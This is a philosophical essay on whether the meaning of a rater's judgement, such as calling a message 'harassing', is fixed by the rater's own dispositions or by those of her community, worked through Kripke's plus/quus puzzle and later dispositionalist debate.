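# Does a rater's judgement get its meaning from the rater or from the community?

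## What has to be settled when a rater makes a judgement

Some philosophers of language think a word's meaning comes from how the individual speaker tends to use it, while others think it comes from the community of people who use the word with her. The dispute took its present form in 1982, when the American philosopher Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It bears on any practice in which people sort things under words, including rating. A rater's job is to judge items, for example to say whether a message is harassing or which of two replies is better. The raters who judge the same items form a pool. When one of them calls a message "harassing", something must settle which messages that word covers.

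Take an invented pool of ten raters, one of whom is Ana. They read five messages and say of each whether it is harassing.

| Message | Ana | The other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A threat | Yes | All yes |
| 2. A mocking joke | Steadily yes | Steadily no |
| 3. A long abusive thread | No when tired, yes when rested | All yes |
| 4. An insult in a dialect that none of the ten knows | No, but would say yes on learning what it means | All no, but would say yes on learning what it means |
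| 5. A message that splits the pool | Yes | Four yes, five no |

Message 1 poses no problem. Ana disagrees with all the other raters on message 2, but she gives the same judgement every time she sees it. Her judgement of message 3 changes with how tired she is. The pool is unanimous on message 4, but only because nobody in it can read the insult. There is no majority in the pool on message 5.

### Meaning, truth and evidence

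Ana's judgement that the joke is harassing raises three separate questions: what "harassing" means when she uses it, whether her judgement is true, and what it is evidence of.

Meaning comes first, because the other two depend on it. The extension of a word is the set of things to which the word correctly applies. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989), a survey of the debate that followed Kripke's book, uses "horse" as an example. If the word means horse, it applies correctly to all horses and to nothing else, even if someone on a dark night mistakes a cow for a horse and calls it one. The extension of Ana's word therefore differs from the list of messages she has labelled. It includes messages that nobody has sent yet, and it may exclude a few that she labelled by mistake. We want to know whether the joke belongs to that set.

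What a speaker intends by a word is a separate question from what the word means in the language. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, finds both questions in Kripke's text and argues that Kripke moves from one to the other without noticing. Intention and meaning may be closely tied. Perhaps "+" means addition just because people usually intend addition by it. But on the face of it, Ana might intend something unusual by "harassing" while the English word keeps its usual meaning. The two families of theories disagree about whether what she means can really differ from what her community means.

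Suppose we knew the extension of "harassing". Ana's verdict on the joke would then be true if the joke fell within it and false if not, which depends partly on who sent the joke, to whom, and after what. So a verdict can be false even when nothing is wrong with what the rater means by the word. Message 4 is the clearest case. It is natural to say that all ten raters share a word that covers the insult but lack a fact about the insult. We could similarly say of message 3 that Ana is tired and misses things in a long thread. Message 2 is harder to describe. Either Ana and the others mean the same thing by "harassing" and somebody is wrong about the joke, or they mean different things by it and all ten verdicts may be true.

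Whoever collects the verdicts also wants them as evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) concerns raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on a reward learned from raters' judgements. The paper distinguishes verdicts that are evidence about the facts from verdicts that are evidence about what a community believes or prefers, for instance about whether a text violates the community's standards of offensiveness. A rater can provide the second kind of evidence because she is good at detecting what the community believes, or merely because she belongs to a representative pool, so her own belief is one of those being counted. Ana's yes to the joke would be a poor guess at what her colleagues think, but as one answer in a sample of ten it counts as much as any other.

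Whether a verdict is true is a separate question from what it is evidence for. Ana's tired no to message 3 may be false but still be good evidence that she needs a break. A rater who, to go home early, ticks yes for everything gives a true verdict on the threat, but that verdict is no evidence about the threat. What a verdict is evidence for also depends on what it means. If Ana's word covers more than her colleagues' word does, her yes is good evidence that the joke falls under her word, but much weaker evidence that it falls under theirs.

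### Metasemantics and dispositions

Metasemantics studies what makes a word mean what it does. A lexicographer who reports that "harassing" covers threats is doing semantics, while someone who asks what about Ana, or about English speakers, makes that report correct is doing metasemantics. The summary in PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* presents Kripke's challenge as a metasemantic one ("Kripkenstein" is the nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him). The challenge is to explain what makes "table" a word for talking about tables in a speaker's idiolect, meaning her own language considered apart from anyone else's.

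Many answers appeal to dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. All ten raters would say yes to message 4 if they learned what the insult means, and they have this disposition even if nobody ever explains the dialect to them.

A person can keep a disposition even when something stops her from acting on it. Boghossian points out that dispositions show themselves only when nothing interferes. A speaker who set out for Alpha Centauri would probably die before she could name anything there, but that alone does not prove that she lacks a disposition to call the horses there "horse". Similarly, Ana may still have her disposition to say yes to abusive threads on an evening when she is too tired to act on it. But she could also be described as having two dispositions, one for when she is rested and one for when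 she is tired. The table fits either description, and anyone who holds that meaning consists of dispositions will have to choose between them.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle begins with arithmetic, where the rules for using a word seem as clear as they ever get. Each person has done only finitely many sums, so some numbers are larger than any that person has added. To keep the figures small, suppose Ana has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and answers 125.

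Her answer seems correct in two ways, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* keeps carefully apart. It is correct arithmetically, since 125 is the sum of the two numbers, and this would be so whatever anyone meant by anything. It also seems correct metalinguistically: given that Ana means addition by "+", 125 is the only answer that accords with her meaning. Kripke now introduces a sceptic, who leaves the arithmetic alone and attacks the claim about the word. Perhaps Ana never meant addition by "+". Perhaps she meant another function, for which Kripke invents the name "quus":

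x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Twelve quus ten is 22 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. If Ana has always meant quus by "+" and wants to keep using the sign that way, she should have answered 5.

Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the puzzle is to find that fact.

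The record of Ana's past sums does not show which function she means by "+". In each of those sums both numbers were below 57, and for such numbers the two functions give the same result, so every entry fits both hypotheses equally well. A longer record would rule out this particular quus, but the sceptic could then pick another that differs from addition just beyond the end of that record. Other people's records do not help either. *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider's handout for students, lists among the replies to consider that Ana presumably intends to use "+" as others do, and some of them have added 68 and 57 before. But the sums that human beings have ever done are finite in number, so some function agrees with addition on every one of them and differs from it later.

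Guardo thinks the puzzle applies to old cases too. Suppose Ana had once met 68 + 57 and answered 125. Her answer and what she meant by "+" are separate facts about her past, so the answer might not have accorded with what she meant. Somebody who meant quus and got confused would have given the same answer as somebody who meant plus and got it right. If Guardo is right, those who present the puzzle as one about new cases have understated it.

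A better reply to the sceptic is that nobody learns addition from a bare list of examples, and that Ana remembers learning a procedure that rules out quus. To add two numbers, she was to count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the marbles in the new heap. Kripke answers that these instructions consist of words too. By "count" Ana may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except where one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. Everything she has done with marbles so far fits both meanings. An instruction that explains "count" will contain further words, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about those, even if Ana gave herself the instructions silently. As Boghossian reads Kripke, a thought about how to use a word helps to fix the word's meaning only if we already assume the right interpretation of the thought.

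Kripke goes through a good many other candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists among them a distinctive inner experience of meaning plus, a mental image, a machine that embodies the addition function, and the greater simplicity of the hypothesis that Ana means addition. He rejects them all. Sider compresses the resulting argument into three steps:

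1. No facts about me determine that my "+" means addition rather than quaddition (the longer name for quus).
2. If no facts about me determine this, then it is not true that I mean addition rather than quaddition.
3. Therefore, it is not true that I mean addition rather than quaddition.

### From "plus" to "harassing"

The same argument works for words unrelated to numbers. The standard example is "grue", which describes a thing that is green before some chosen time and blue thereafter. Until that time, every past use of "green" that fits green things also fits grue things.

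Suppose Ana has rated four thousand messages, all in prose. Let a message be "quarassing" if it is in prose and harassing, or in verse and friendly. Her four thousand verdicts fit "quarassing" as well as they fit "harassing". Tomorrow she has to rate an abusive limerick. She ought to say yes if she has meant harassing all along, but no if she has meant quarassing. Her employer's guidelines may define a harassing message as one that would intimidate or demean the person who receives it. But Ana has only ever applied "demean" to prose, so the same question arises about what she means by that word.

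The rival extensions of "harassing" need not be bizarre. One contains the messages whose senders want to hurt someone, and another contains the messages that would hurt an ordinary recipient, whatever the sender wanted. Every message the pool has seen so far may have belonged to both sets or to neither. The sender of the joke perhaps meant no harm, and Ana says it is harassing while the other nine say it isn't. All ten may have had the same training, read the same guidelines and given the same verdicts until that morning, but none of this shows which set any of them had in mind.

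If asked, Ana may reply that the sender's intention is irrelevant, and for everyday purposes that would settle the matter. The sceptic will point out that her reply adds a sentence to the record, and that the meaning of "intention" can be questioned in the same way as the meaning of "count".

"Harassing" is a harder case than "plus" in one respect. Everybody agrees on what 68 and 57 add up to, so the doubt in Kripke's example is only about what the word means. There is no agreed list of harassing messages to check the verdict on the joke against, so a count of votes alone doesn't show whether the raters disagree about the meaning of the word or about the message.

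### What constitutes meaning

Boghossian argues that the sceptic's puzzle is about what constitutes meaning, not how we find out about it, although the conversation with the sceptic makes it look like a problem about knowledge. The sceptic allows Ana to know everything she has said and done, everything that has passed through her mind, and every physical fact about her. If she still cannot point to anything that makes it true that she meant plus, the reason must be that there is no such fact.

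This is also why simplicity does not help. Addition is a simpler function than quus, but that would be a good reason to prefer the hypothesis that Ana means addition only if we already understood what it is for her to mean one or the other, which is the question in dispute.

According to Boghossian, the British philosopher Crispin Wright agrees that the problem is about what constitutes meaning but still gives knowledge a role. Wright requires any solution to allow that speakers can know what they mean without inferring it. Boghossian replies that Kripke's argument doesn't need this condition. Even on Wright's view, though, learning more about Ana would not solve the puzzle. Her employer could interview her for a week and log every click, and would still need to know which of the facts about her make her word mean what it does.

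The sceptic asks what Ana meant in the past because someone who doubted the present meaning of words could hardly begin the conversation. But if nothing settled that she meant plus yesterday, nothing settles that she means it today.

### Two theories built on dispositions

An adequate answer must meet what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Constitution Demand, to produce a fact that makes it the case that Ana means plus, and the Normativity Demand, to show how that fact determines which uses of the word are correct. Dispositions are an attractive candidate because they cover cases Ana has not yet met. She had never added 68 and 57, but for years she would have answered 125 if asked. Likewise, she may have a disposition to say yes to abusive limericks before she has seen one. Kripke rejects dispositions too, arguing that a person's dispositions are finite, that some of them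 are dispositions to make mistakes, and that what someone would say need not be what she ought to say. Many philosophers think a careful dispositional theory can survive these objections, but they disagree about whose dispositions it should include.

On the individual theory, or solipsistic dispositionalism, a speaker's own dispositions fix what she means by her words. Its defenders reject the first premise of Sider's argument, because they think facts about Ana do determine what she means. On the communal theory, or communitarian dispositionalism, the dispositions of a community of speakers fix what its members mean. Its defenders can concede that facts about Ana alone are not enough and reject the second premise instead, since facts about other people may supply what is missing. Kripke, by contrast, proposes on Wittgenstein's behalf that no fact fixes meaning, but that communal agreement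 licenses talk of it.

For the joke in message 2, the individual theory focuses on Ana's consistent yes, and the communal theory on the consistent no of the people around her. "Solipsistic" is an unkind label for the individual theory. Here it means only that the theory leaves other people out of its account of what fixes meaning, whereas a solipsist in philosophy is usually someone who thinks that nothing exists outside her own mind. Ana can hold the individual theory and still believe that her nine colleagues exist, argue with them, and have learnt the word "harassing" from one of them.

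## The view that the rater's own dispositions fix the meaning

Defenders of the individual theory can state it in one line:

> A speaker means F by a word if and only if, in conditions C, she is disposed to apply the word to all and only the Fs.

Here F is a property, such as being a horse, and C stands for the favourable conditions, those in which a speaker's responses count towards fixing what she means. Lane quotes Kripke's version of the theory for "+" in full in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*. On this version, Ana means a certain function by "+" if, when asked about any two numbers, she is disposed to reply with that function's value for them.

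Most of the argument about the theory concerns C. Without C, the theory has to count every disposition Ana has, including those that show only when she is drunk. But a theorist cannot use the notion of meaning to specify C, because the aim is to explain meaning in terms of something else. If C were "conditions in which Ana uses the word as she means it", the formula would hold for every speaker and explain nothing. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, treats this ban on using meaning as a requirement on every dispositional theory. Boghossian extends the ban to beliefs and intentions, which have contents much as words have meanings.

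### The case for the theory

Guardo illustrates the theory's appeal with an invented word. Suppose speakers have used "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when perfectly ripe, and they now see a shade that is new to them. Their past use cannot settle whether the shade is karatakai. But each use displayed only one of their countless dispositions, and the others included dispositions about the new shade.

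The theory also fits a naturalistic picture of the world, on which facts about people are natural facts. Ana would say yes to an abusive limerick because of the way her brain is now, just as a glass is fragile because of the structure it has now. Guardo explains that, on this view, someone who knew enough could in principle work out what our words mean from our brains and from information about how we have used the words and in what surroundings. A rival explanation of why "karatakai" applies to the new shade is that speakers have grasped a universal, an abstract property that all karatakai things share. Supporters of that explanation have to say how a brain can grasp one.

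Meaning also seems to belong to the person who means something, as the individual theory says. If nine strangers replaced the other nine raters overnight, Ana would still mean the same thing by "harassing". The theory also allows her to mean something unusual by a common word.

### Numbers too large to add

Kripke's finitude objection is that people do not have enough dispositions. If someone asks Ana to add two numbers of a trillion digits each, she will die before she finishes reading the question. Her dispositions therefore match addition only up to a point, and they equally match a function that, like quus, agrees with addition up to that point and gives 5 beyond it. Guardo notes that Ana might have infinitely many dispositions and still have none about sums like this one, so the problem is not strictly that her dispositions are finite in number. Boghossian restates the objection for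 ordinary words. Some horses are too far away or died too long ago for us to meet, so nobody can be disposed to call every horse "horse", and perhaps we mean *nearby horse*. By the same reasoning, Ana might use "harassing" to mean *harassing and short enough for me to read*.

One reply is to idealise and say that Ana would give the sum if she lived long enough and had enough brain. Kripke objects that nobody can know what she would do with a brain stuffed with extra matter. Boghossian answers with a point from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. We know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with the pressure on it, even though nobody knows everything that would be true if molecules met the conditions of the ideal gas laws. But not every idealisation is legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, yet no one concludes that tortoises have the ability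 to overtake hares. Boghossian admits that we have no systematic account of which idealisations are legitimate, but he thinks it is up to Kripke to show that the one applied to Ana is not.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, rules, and finks* (2007), reject the view that Ana has a disposition to add any two numbers but something masks it, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. They argue that at least some of what interferes is intrinsic to the agent and relatively permanent. Ana's mortality and limited attention are part of her, unlike the packing, which someone can remove from the glass.

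A more detailed reply, which needs neither an enlarged brain nor a masked disposition, starts from Blackburn's (1984) proposal that a person has extended dispositions. She may be disposed to take each step towards an answer even if she could never live to give it. Jared Warren built on this idea in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). His is the version of the individual theory that most recent critics discuss. Guardo sets out Warren's distinction between simple, complex and composite dispositions.

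If someone asks Ana for 2 + 3, she says 5 at once, and that is a simple disposition. She cannot answer 68 + 57 at once, but she gets there in steps: 8 and 7 make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1; then 6, 5 and the carried 1 make 12, so she writes 12 in front of the 5. That is a complex disposition to answer 125. Now take one of Guardo's examples, 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825, and suppose that Ana adds so slowly that she would die before finishing the fourteenth of its fifteen columns. She has neither a simple nor a complex disposition to give the total, which is 945,366,953,405,264. But consider some of the columns separately, counting from the right:

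| Column | Ana adds | She writes | She carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 + 5 = 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 2nd | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3rd | 4 + 8 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 4th | 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 14th | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 15th | 7 + 2 = 9 | 9 | 0 |

Ana would never complete the last two rows during the sum, but she could do either of them now if someone gave it to her on its own. On Warren's definition, she has a composite disposition to give the total if her dispositions to do each row, linked together, would produce it. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so two hundred small dispositions (10 × 10 × 2) cover any column in an addition of any length.

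Guardo finds this reply to the finitude objection promising. A sceptic can still ask why Ana's column sums combine into addition rather than into a procedure that changes after the thousandth column, which she has never reached. It is also unclear how far the reply applies to "harassing". A long sum breaks up into columns, but a message can be harassing as a whole even if no single sentence in it is. If a message were too long for Ana to finish reading in her lifetime, she may have no set of smaller dispositions that together yield a verdict on it.

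### Dispositions to make mistakes

In Boghossian's example, someone who mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night is disposed to call such cows "horse". If a word means whatever the speaker is disposed to apply it to, under any conditions, then by "horse" she means *horse or cow*, and she makes no mistake about the cow. She can never misapply the word, since it covers whatever she is disposed to apply it to. Message 3 raises a worse problem for this crude theory, because Ana's yes when rested and her no when tired would both count, so her word would both cover the abusive thread and not cover it.

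The remedy is to count only some of a speaker's dispositions, and Warren uses three conditions to pick them out. As Guardo explains them, a situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with how her mind works. A disposition is general for a class of situations if she gives the response in the overwhelming majority of them. An answer is stable if checking and rechecking tend to produce it again. Ana means addition by "+" if, in normal situations, she has a general disposition to give the sum as her stable answer. If she once forgets to carry a 1, she has made a mistake in addition rather than correctly followed some other rule, because in normal situations she nearly always carries the 1.

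For message 3, only Ana's rested yes meets these conditions, because tiredness interferes with her mind. Her word therefore applies to the thread, and her tired no is false. This is so even if she spends most of her working life tired, since a general disposition only has to hold across normal situations.

The claim that tiredness interferes needs some support. Berg (2025) points out in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that a speaker would presumably respond differently without oxygen, yet nobody thinks that oxygen interferes with her mind. Warren answers by appealing to the situations in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which contained oxygen. They presumably contained tired people too, so Warren would have to add that tiredness hampers what the mechanisms evolved to do. This seems plausible, although Berg is not sure how persuasive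 the appeal to evolution is.

Suppose Ana is rested and undistracted when she judges message 2. She steadily says yes and the others steadily say no, so the joke falls under her word "harassing" but not under theirs. By Warren's conditions, Ana and the others mean different things by the word, and all ten verdicts may be true. That is a lot to conclude from one joke, and the same would follow from any steady difference between two raters. On this view, then, a rater could hardly ever be steadily wrong.

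Berg supports this point with an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could not tell elms from beeches. Someone like Putnam might call trees of both kinds "elm" every time, even in good light and with a clear head. By Warren's conditions, she means *elm or beech*. Yet she may well agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them, so she would expect some of her verdicts to be mistaken. Ana may be in the same position with jokes. Warren admits that some errors may survive his three conditions. Berg thinks he cannot consistently admit this, because if the dispositions that pass his conditions settle what a speaker means, the verdicts they produce cannot be mistaken.

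Berg also doubts that stability narrows down the candidates as far as Warren needs. Say that someone "temporally quadds" if she computes quus on prime-numbered attempts at a sum and adds on the rest. Suppose Ana answers 125 to 68 + 57 every time. Her answers differ from temporal quadding only on the prime-numbered attempts, and these become rarer as she goes on. There are 25 primes in the first 100 numbers, but only 78,498 in the first million. The proportion of answers that differ falls towards zero, so her answers are stable for temporal quadding as well as for addition.

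Warren could reply that the answer "125" is what has to be stable, and that a function which depends on the number of the attempt is not a candidate for the meaning of "+". This reply assumes that the hundredth question is the same as the first, and that the hundredth "125" is the same answer as the first. Lane argues that dispositionalists are not entitled to that assumption. If nothing settles what counts as going on in the same way with "+", nothing settles what counts as giving the same answer either.

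### The privilege argument

Suppose that Warren's conditions do pick out the dispositions we want. Guardo argues that the individual theory would still be in trouble. His privilege argument develops some remarks by Boghossian and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. Applied to Ana and the abusive thread, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ana has a disposition to say yes to the thread when rested, and also a disposition to say no to it when tired.
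2. On the individual theory, her rested disposition helps to fix what she means by "harassing" and her tired disposition does not.
3. Anyone who reduces meaning to dispositions of one kind has to explain why that kind matters and the others do not.
4. Dispositionalists have no such explanation that avoids assuming what Ana means.
5. Therefore, dispositionalists have not explained what makes her word mean what it does.

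Premise 1 is about dispositions Ana has now. At breakfast, when she is fully awake, she is already disposed to say no to the thread at midnight. Guardo contrasts this with dispositions a person would acquire only if something, such as a drug, changed her. Nobody has to explain why those do not count, because she does not have them. Premise 2 is what a dispositionalist has to say to answer the objection from error.

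Guardo thinks the demand in premise 3 is fair because we make it of every reduction. Neuroscientists hold that the brain stores general knowledge, such as that elephants have trunks, in the neocortex. We expect them to say what is special about the neocortex, and they can point to patients with brain lesions and to brain imaging. Similarly, identifying water with H2O succeeds because it explains why water freezes when it does. Words have correct and incorrect uses, so a dispositionalist should be able to explain why the answer Ana gives when rested is the correct one. "Correct" here need only mean the way she should use the word if she wants to tell the truth.

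A dispositionalist could answer the objection from error by finding conditions C that yield the familiar meanings, or by accepting that our words mean something stranger than we thought. Neither reply would answer the privilege argument. If Warren's conditions yield the familiar meanings, his theory is not absurd, but meaning may still not consist in general, stable responses in normal situations.

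Premise 4 is the one to attack, and Guardo considers three attempts to do so. Someone might say that the rested disposition counts because Ana's rested yes is the right response. This explanation is circular, because her yes is right only if the thread falls under her word, and on the individual theory the thread falls under her word only because her rested disposition counts.

Perhaps the rested disposition counts because it is the one Ana has in ideal conditions. For addition, those conditions might include a life long enough for any sum and a brain with enough extra matter to work it out. Guardo grants that Ana would always give the sum in those conditions, but he denies that we learn anything from this about her as she is. A diamond cup is not fragile just because it would break if someone first gave it the structure of glass and then struck it. If Ana means addition, that is supposed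 to be true of her now, so it cannot consist in what she would do with a different brain.

A dispositionalist might therefore leave her brain unchanged and suppose only that she has a very long life and enough paper and pencils. She would then keep any incurable bad habits she has in arithmetic, so she would get some sums wrong. There may be other conditions in which she would get every sum right with the same brain. But calling those conditions ideal for that reason assumes that "+" means addition, which is what the dispositionalist has to explain. Berg finds a similar worry in Kripke's book. If Ana means quus, then with unlimited time and perfect concentration she will answer 5 to 68 + 57. We expect the idealised Ana to answer 125 because we already take her to mean addition.

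Boghossian has a different objection to ideal conditions. If they rule out mistakes, then for every word there are circumstances in which the speaker cannot be wrong about whether it applies. This is plausible for "pain" but hard to believe for "square", since a table's shape does not depend on anyone's judgement, however good. A dispositionalist could perhaps accept the consequence for "harassing", which may fall somewhere in between, but the theory is meant to cover all words.

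Guardo regards the appeal to standard conditions, those in which we usually speak, as the most promising of the three. It is not obviously circular, because we can observe the conditions in which people usually speak. He takes standard conditions to be normal in Warren's sense as well, but a rater's conditions could be standard without being normal. If Ana mainly judges long threads at the end of ten-hour shifts, she is usually exhausted when she judges them, and the "no" she gives when tired would fix the meaning. A dispositionalist might want to exclude those shifts because they make raters miss things, but whether Ana missed anything in the thread depends on what her word covers.

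A dispositionalist who appeals to standard conditions in arithmetic must again let composite dispositions count, because nobody is disposed in those conditions to give the total of two enormous numbers. Guardo replies that a composite disposition is not a disposition to give the total, just as someone who has bought the bricks for a house has not bought a house. Suppose Ana is disposed to work through a certain long sum to the end but, because of a bad habit, to get it wrong. She also has all the smaller dispositions that would give the right total if she put them together. It is hard to see why these smaller dispositions should outweigh what she would actually do, unless we assume that she means addition. Also, nobody has explained why the conditions in which we usually speak should matter more than others in fixing what we mean.

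Guardo accepts that these three attempts are not the only possible ones, so premise 4 is more a challenge to dispositionalists than a proof. He suspects that no attempt will succeed, because he thinks there are no facts about reference for dispositions to explain.

### Message 4 and full information

Ana's "no" to the dialect insult in message 4 meets Warren's three conditions. She is rested, nothing interferes with her mind, and rereading the message does not help her understand it. So on this view, her word does not apply to the insult. This seems wrong, because she would take back her "no" as a mistake once she learned what the insult means.

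Conditions C could require that Ana be fully informed, so that what she would say then fixes what she means. Berg discusses a theory of this kind by Johnson and Nado, on which someone means red by "red" if she would apply it to red things given all the relevant information. But which information is relevant depends on what the speaker means. The sender's state of mind is relevant if Ana's "harassing" is about what senders want, but not if it is about how messages affect the people who receive them. Even if we gave her all the facts, she would need a standard for picking out the relevant ones, and the sceptic asks what makes it the case that she has one standard rather than another.

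Information is also of no use to Ana unless she believes it, and beliefs have contents. In message 4, the information she lacks is itself about what some dialect words mean. Boghossian turns this into a general argument against favourable conditions. Almost any stimulus can produce almost any belief in someone with suitable other beliefs. A man who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, may take it for a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, because he thinks all the birds nearby are magpies, or because he trusts the Pope and thinks the Pope called it a magpie. A theorist who wants conditions in which the man calls only magpies "magpie" must exclude every such set of beliefs, and there is no limit to their number. To exclude them without talking about content, she would already have to know what makes something a belief with a certain content, and then she would not need a dispositional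 theory.

It is also hard to tell information from persuasion. Suppose a lecturer convinces Ana that only repeated messages can be harassing. She may have learned something about harassment, or she may have begun to use the word differently. "Fully informed" has to include what she learns but exclude changes in what she means, and we cannot separate the two without knowing what she meant before the lecture. Berg makes a related point about changes of mind. If Ana's uninformed dispositions had already settled that her word did not cover the insult, learning the dialect would give her no reason to change her verdict. A dispositionalist can reply that the informed disposition was the one that counted all along, but then has to explain why, as with the rested disposition.

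### Reference under ideal conditions

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Reliability of Case Judgments*, keeps the appeal to full information but does not try to reduce meaning to anything else. According to his dispositional doctrine of reference, a term refers to a kind of thing if and only if its users would probably, under ideal conditions, apply it to all and only the things of that kind. Ideal conditions include clear thinking, plenty of time, no silly mistakes and access to all the relevant evidence. The person who has the concept determines which evidence is relevant. That evidence may profoundly change her ideas about the thing, as when someone who counted dolphins as fish learns some biology. On this doctrine, Ana's word covers the insult in message 4, provided she would treat the insult's meaning as relevant.

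Strevens thinks that the doctrine holds on any reasonable theory of reference, though he does not offer it as a definition of reference. If it failed for some concept, he argues, the people who have that concept would have no realistic prospect of finding out what they were thinking about, even if they knew everything that experience could teach them. Something beyond the knowable facts would have to connect the concept to its objects, and he regards that as ghostly. He also infers that if judgements about a case stay unstable whatever people do, there is probably no fact about whether the term applies to it. The thread in message 3 is not such a case, because Ana stops wavering once she has slept. If she still wavered over some message when she was rested and knew everything about it, there might be no fact about whether it was harassing in her sense.

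Strevens does not claim that ideal responses make a word refer to what it does. His doctrine could be true even if they merely followed what the word refers to, so the privilege argument has little force against him. For the same reason, his doctrine does not answer Kripke. He acknowledges a circularity in his own argument, which uses philosophical reasoning about reference to defend the reliability of philosophical reasoning, and he compares this to the problem of induction in science. He also writes of a term's "users" in the plural, so one can accept his doctrine without accepting the individual theory.

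### What dispositionalists can still say

Kripke may have made the theory look worse than it is by choosing too demanding a disposition. Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, thinks requiring someone who means addition to be disposed to give every sum is like requiring someone who means prime by "prime" to be disposed to tell whether any given number is prime. He would look instead for a disposition to accept something obvious and close to a definition. His example is the concept *and*, which a person has, roughly, if she would immediately infer each of two claims from their conjunction, and the conjunction from the two claims, provided she considers the inference and has no motivating reason against it.

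Critics of dispositionalism often list exceptions such as confusion, drink, fatigue and eccentric theories, and conclude that the list never ends. Båve replies that his two provisos cover all the psychological exceptions. A neuron may still fail to fire, so he requires only that the person would make the inference sufficiently often. He therefore doesn't need a clause such as "other things being equal", which is hard to spell out without making the theory either false or trivial.

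A theory of "harassing" of this kind might use only obvious cases, such as the threat in message 1. Ana's verdict on the joke would then not help fix what she means, and she and her colleagues could mean the same thing while disagreeing about the joke. So not every steady difference between raters would count as a difference in meaning. But something still has to determine whether the joke falls in the word's extension, and the obvious cases may fit several extensions equally well. Båve confines his account to *and*, and he uses the notion of inference without explaining it, which a theorist who accepts Boghossian's restriction would have to do.

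Someone could also give up the reduction, holding that what Ana means is closely tied to her dispositions without claiming that it consists entirely in them. Guardo allows that a view of this kind may escape the privilege argument, but it leaves some facts about meaning or correctness unexplained. Boghossian accepts this. He concludes that we have to take the contents of thoughts for granted at some level, and that nothing in Kripke's argument shows this to be a mistake.

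Defenders of the reduction can point out that Ana's readiness to accept correction is also a disposition. Perhaps she would withdraw her yes to the joke if she learned that other people don't call such jokes harassing, just as the speaker who confuses elms with beeches would defer to a botanist. Counting this disposition allows a speaker to be consistently wrong by her own standards. Berg objects that it also puts the standard of correctness outside the speaker, which amounts to giving up the individual theory. HeLikewise objects that someone then has to explain what makes other people's use correct.

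## The view that the community's dispositions fix the meaning

The communal theory takes the formula of the individual theory and puts the community where the speaker was:

> A speaker means F by a word if and only if, in conditions C, the members of her community are disposed to apply the word to all and only the Fs.

F and C mean the same as before. The simplest version has no C, so every disposition the community actually has counts. Ana belongs to the community, so her dispositions count too, but only as one person's among many.

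### A standard outside the speaker

When Ana is rested and attentive, she says yes to the joke in message 2 every time. On Warren's version of the individual theory, her word "harassing" therefore applies to the joke. On the communal theory, the word means the same for her as for her colleagues, who consistently say no, so it doesn't apply to the joke and her yes is a mistake, however sure she is.

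The main attraction of the communal theory is that it can explain the difference between seeming right and being right by how other people respond, which we can observe. As Boghossian recalls, Wittgenstein liked to point out that talk of correctness has no content if whatever seems right to me is right.

A comparison with machines supports the idea that the standard has to come from outside. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, imagines two calculators that may be physically identical. The makers of one wanted it to add, but a hardware fault makes it compute another function. The makers of the other wanted it to compute that function. Only the first makes mistakes, and nothing inside either calculator accounts for the difference. Perhaps Ana's brain likewise doesn't settle which of her answers are mistakes. But Blackburn thinks a dispositional theory of the individual could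 survive the comparison, because a person is also disposed to withdraw and replace answers, which may show what she was trying to compute.

The communal theory also fits the way people learn words. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, parents say "table" in front of a table, reward their child for repeating it, and correct her when she says it in front of a chair. They are bringing her dispositions into line with their own.

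Some philosophers hold that the community helps determine what its members think as well as what their words mean. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, opposes the common view that public words get their meanings from the thoughts of the individuals who use them. On his communitarian view, what a person believes depends on what she perceives and how she is disposed to act, including how she is disposed to use meaningful sentences of her community's language. If he is right, we cannot explain the meaning of Ana's word by starting from a thought about harassment that she has independently of any public language.

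### Wright's account of communal assessment

According to Boghossian, the most sustained early treatment of this view is Wright's book *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics*, published in 1980, two years before Kripke's. Wright considers a speaker who disagrees with everyone else about a new case and can't be persuaded to change her mind, as with Ana and the joke. Ana may say that she is at least being faithful to her own understanding of "harassing". Wright denies that she can make sense of this claim on her own, because she can compare her verdict only with how the word now strikes her, and it strikes her as covering the joke.

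Wright then argues that if Ana's disposition to say yes does not amount to recognising how a pattern continues, it is hard to see how it would become recognition just because nine other people happened to share it. McDowell (1984) quotes this passage and describes a precise parallel, in which the community's supposed grasp of the patterns it has committed itself to is as problematic as the individual's.

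So for Wright, the pool can correct Ana, but not because it sees something that she misses. In a passage that Boghossian quotes, he writes that none of us can make sense of correct use except by reference to the authority of communal assent. On his view nothing can correct the pool, because "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet".

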